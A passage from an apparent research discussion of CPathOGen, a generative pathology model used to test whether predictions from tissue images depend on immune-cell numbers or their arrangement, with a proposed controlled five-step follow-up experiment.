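Experiments that predicted gene activity from cell positions couldn't show whether the number of cells or their arrangement mattered. CPathOGen's results give some evidence that number matters more, at least for immune cells, because changing how many there were had a larger effect than moving them.

The weak response to moving immune cells doesn't show that these models ignore arrangement, because the experiment left the tumour cells in place and so didn't test glands, solid nests or single-file strands. A classifier could depend heavily on whether tumour cells form glands and hardly respond when lymphocytes move. Cells within a patch are also at most a few hundred micrometres apart, so the experiment can't show whether a slide-level model responds to lymphocytes a millimetre from the tumour.

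The measured effect could also be too small or too large. If the generator fails to move some of the immune cells, the true effect of the requested rearrangement is larger. If it redraws the stroma wherever a cell leaves or arrives, the new stroma may have caused part of the measured effect.

A stronger version of the experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose patches with at least 20 immune cells, and generate a mixed and a separated version of each with the same cell counts.
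2. Generate a control version in which the same number of immune cells move equally far, but the degree of mixing stays the same.
3. Run segmentation software that played no part in training or selection. Discard sets of images in which cell counts, nuclear size or colour differ noticeably between versions.
4. Measure the cross-type pair correlation in the remaining images to confirm that the arrangement changed as requested.
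5. Compare the effect of separating the cells with the effect of the control.

If separating the immune cells changes the prediction more than moving them equally far while keeping them together, the redrawn tissue is much less likely to explain the change. The same design would work for tumour cells, for example by breaking up the single-file strands of a lobular cancer without changing the number of cells or the size of their nuclei.
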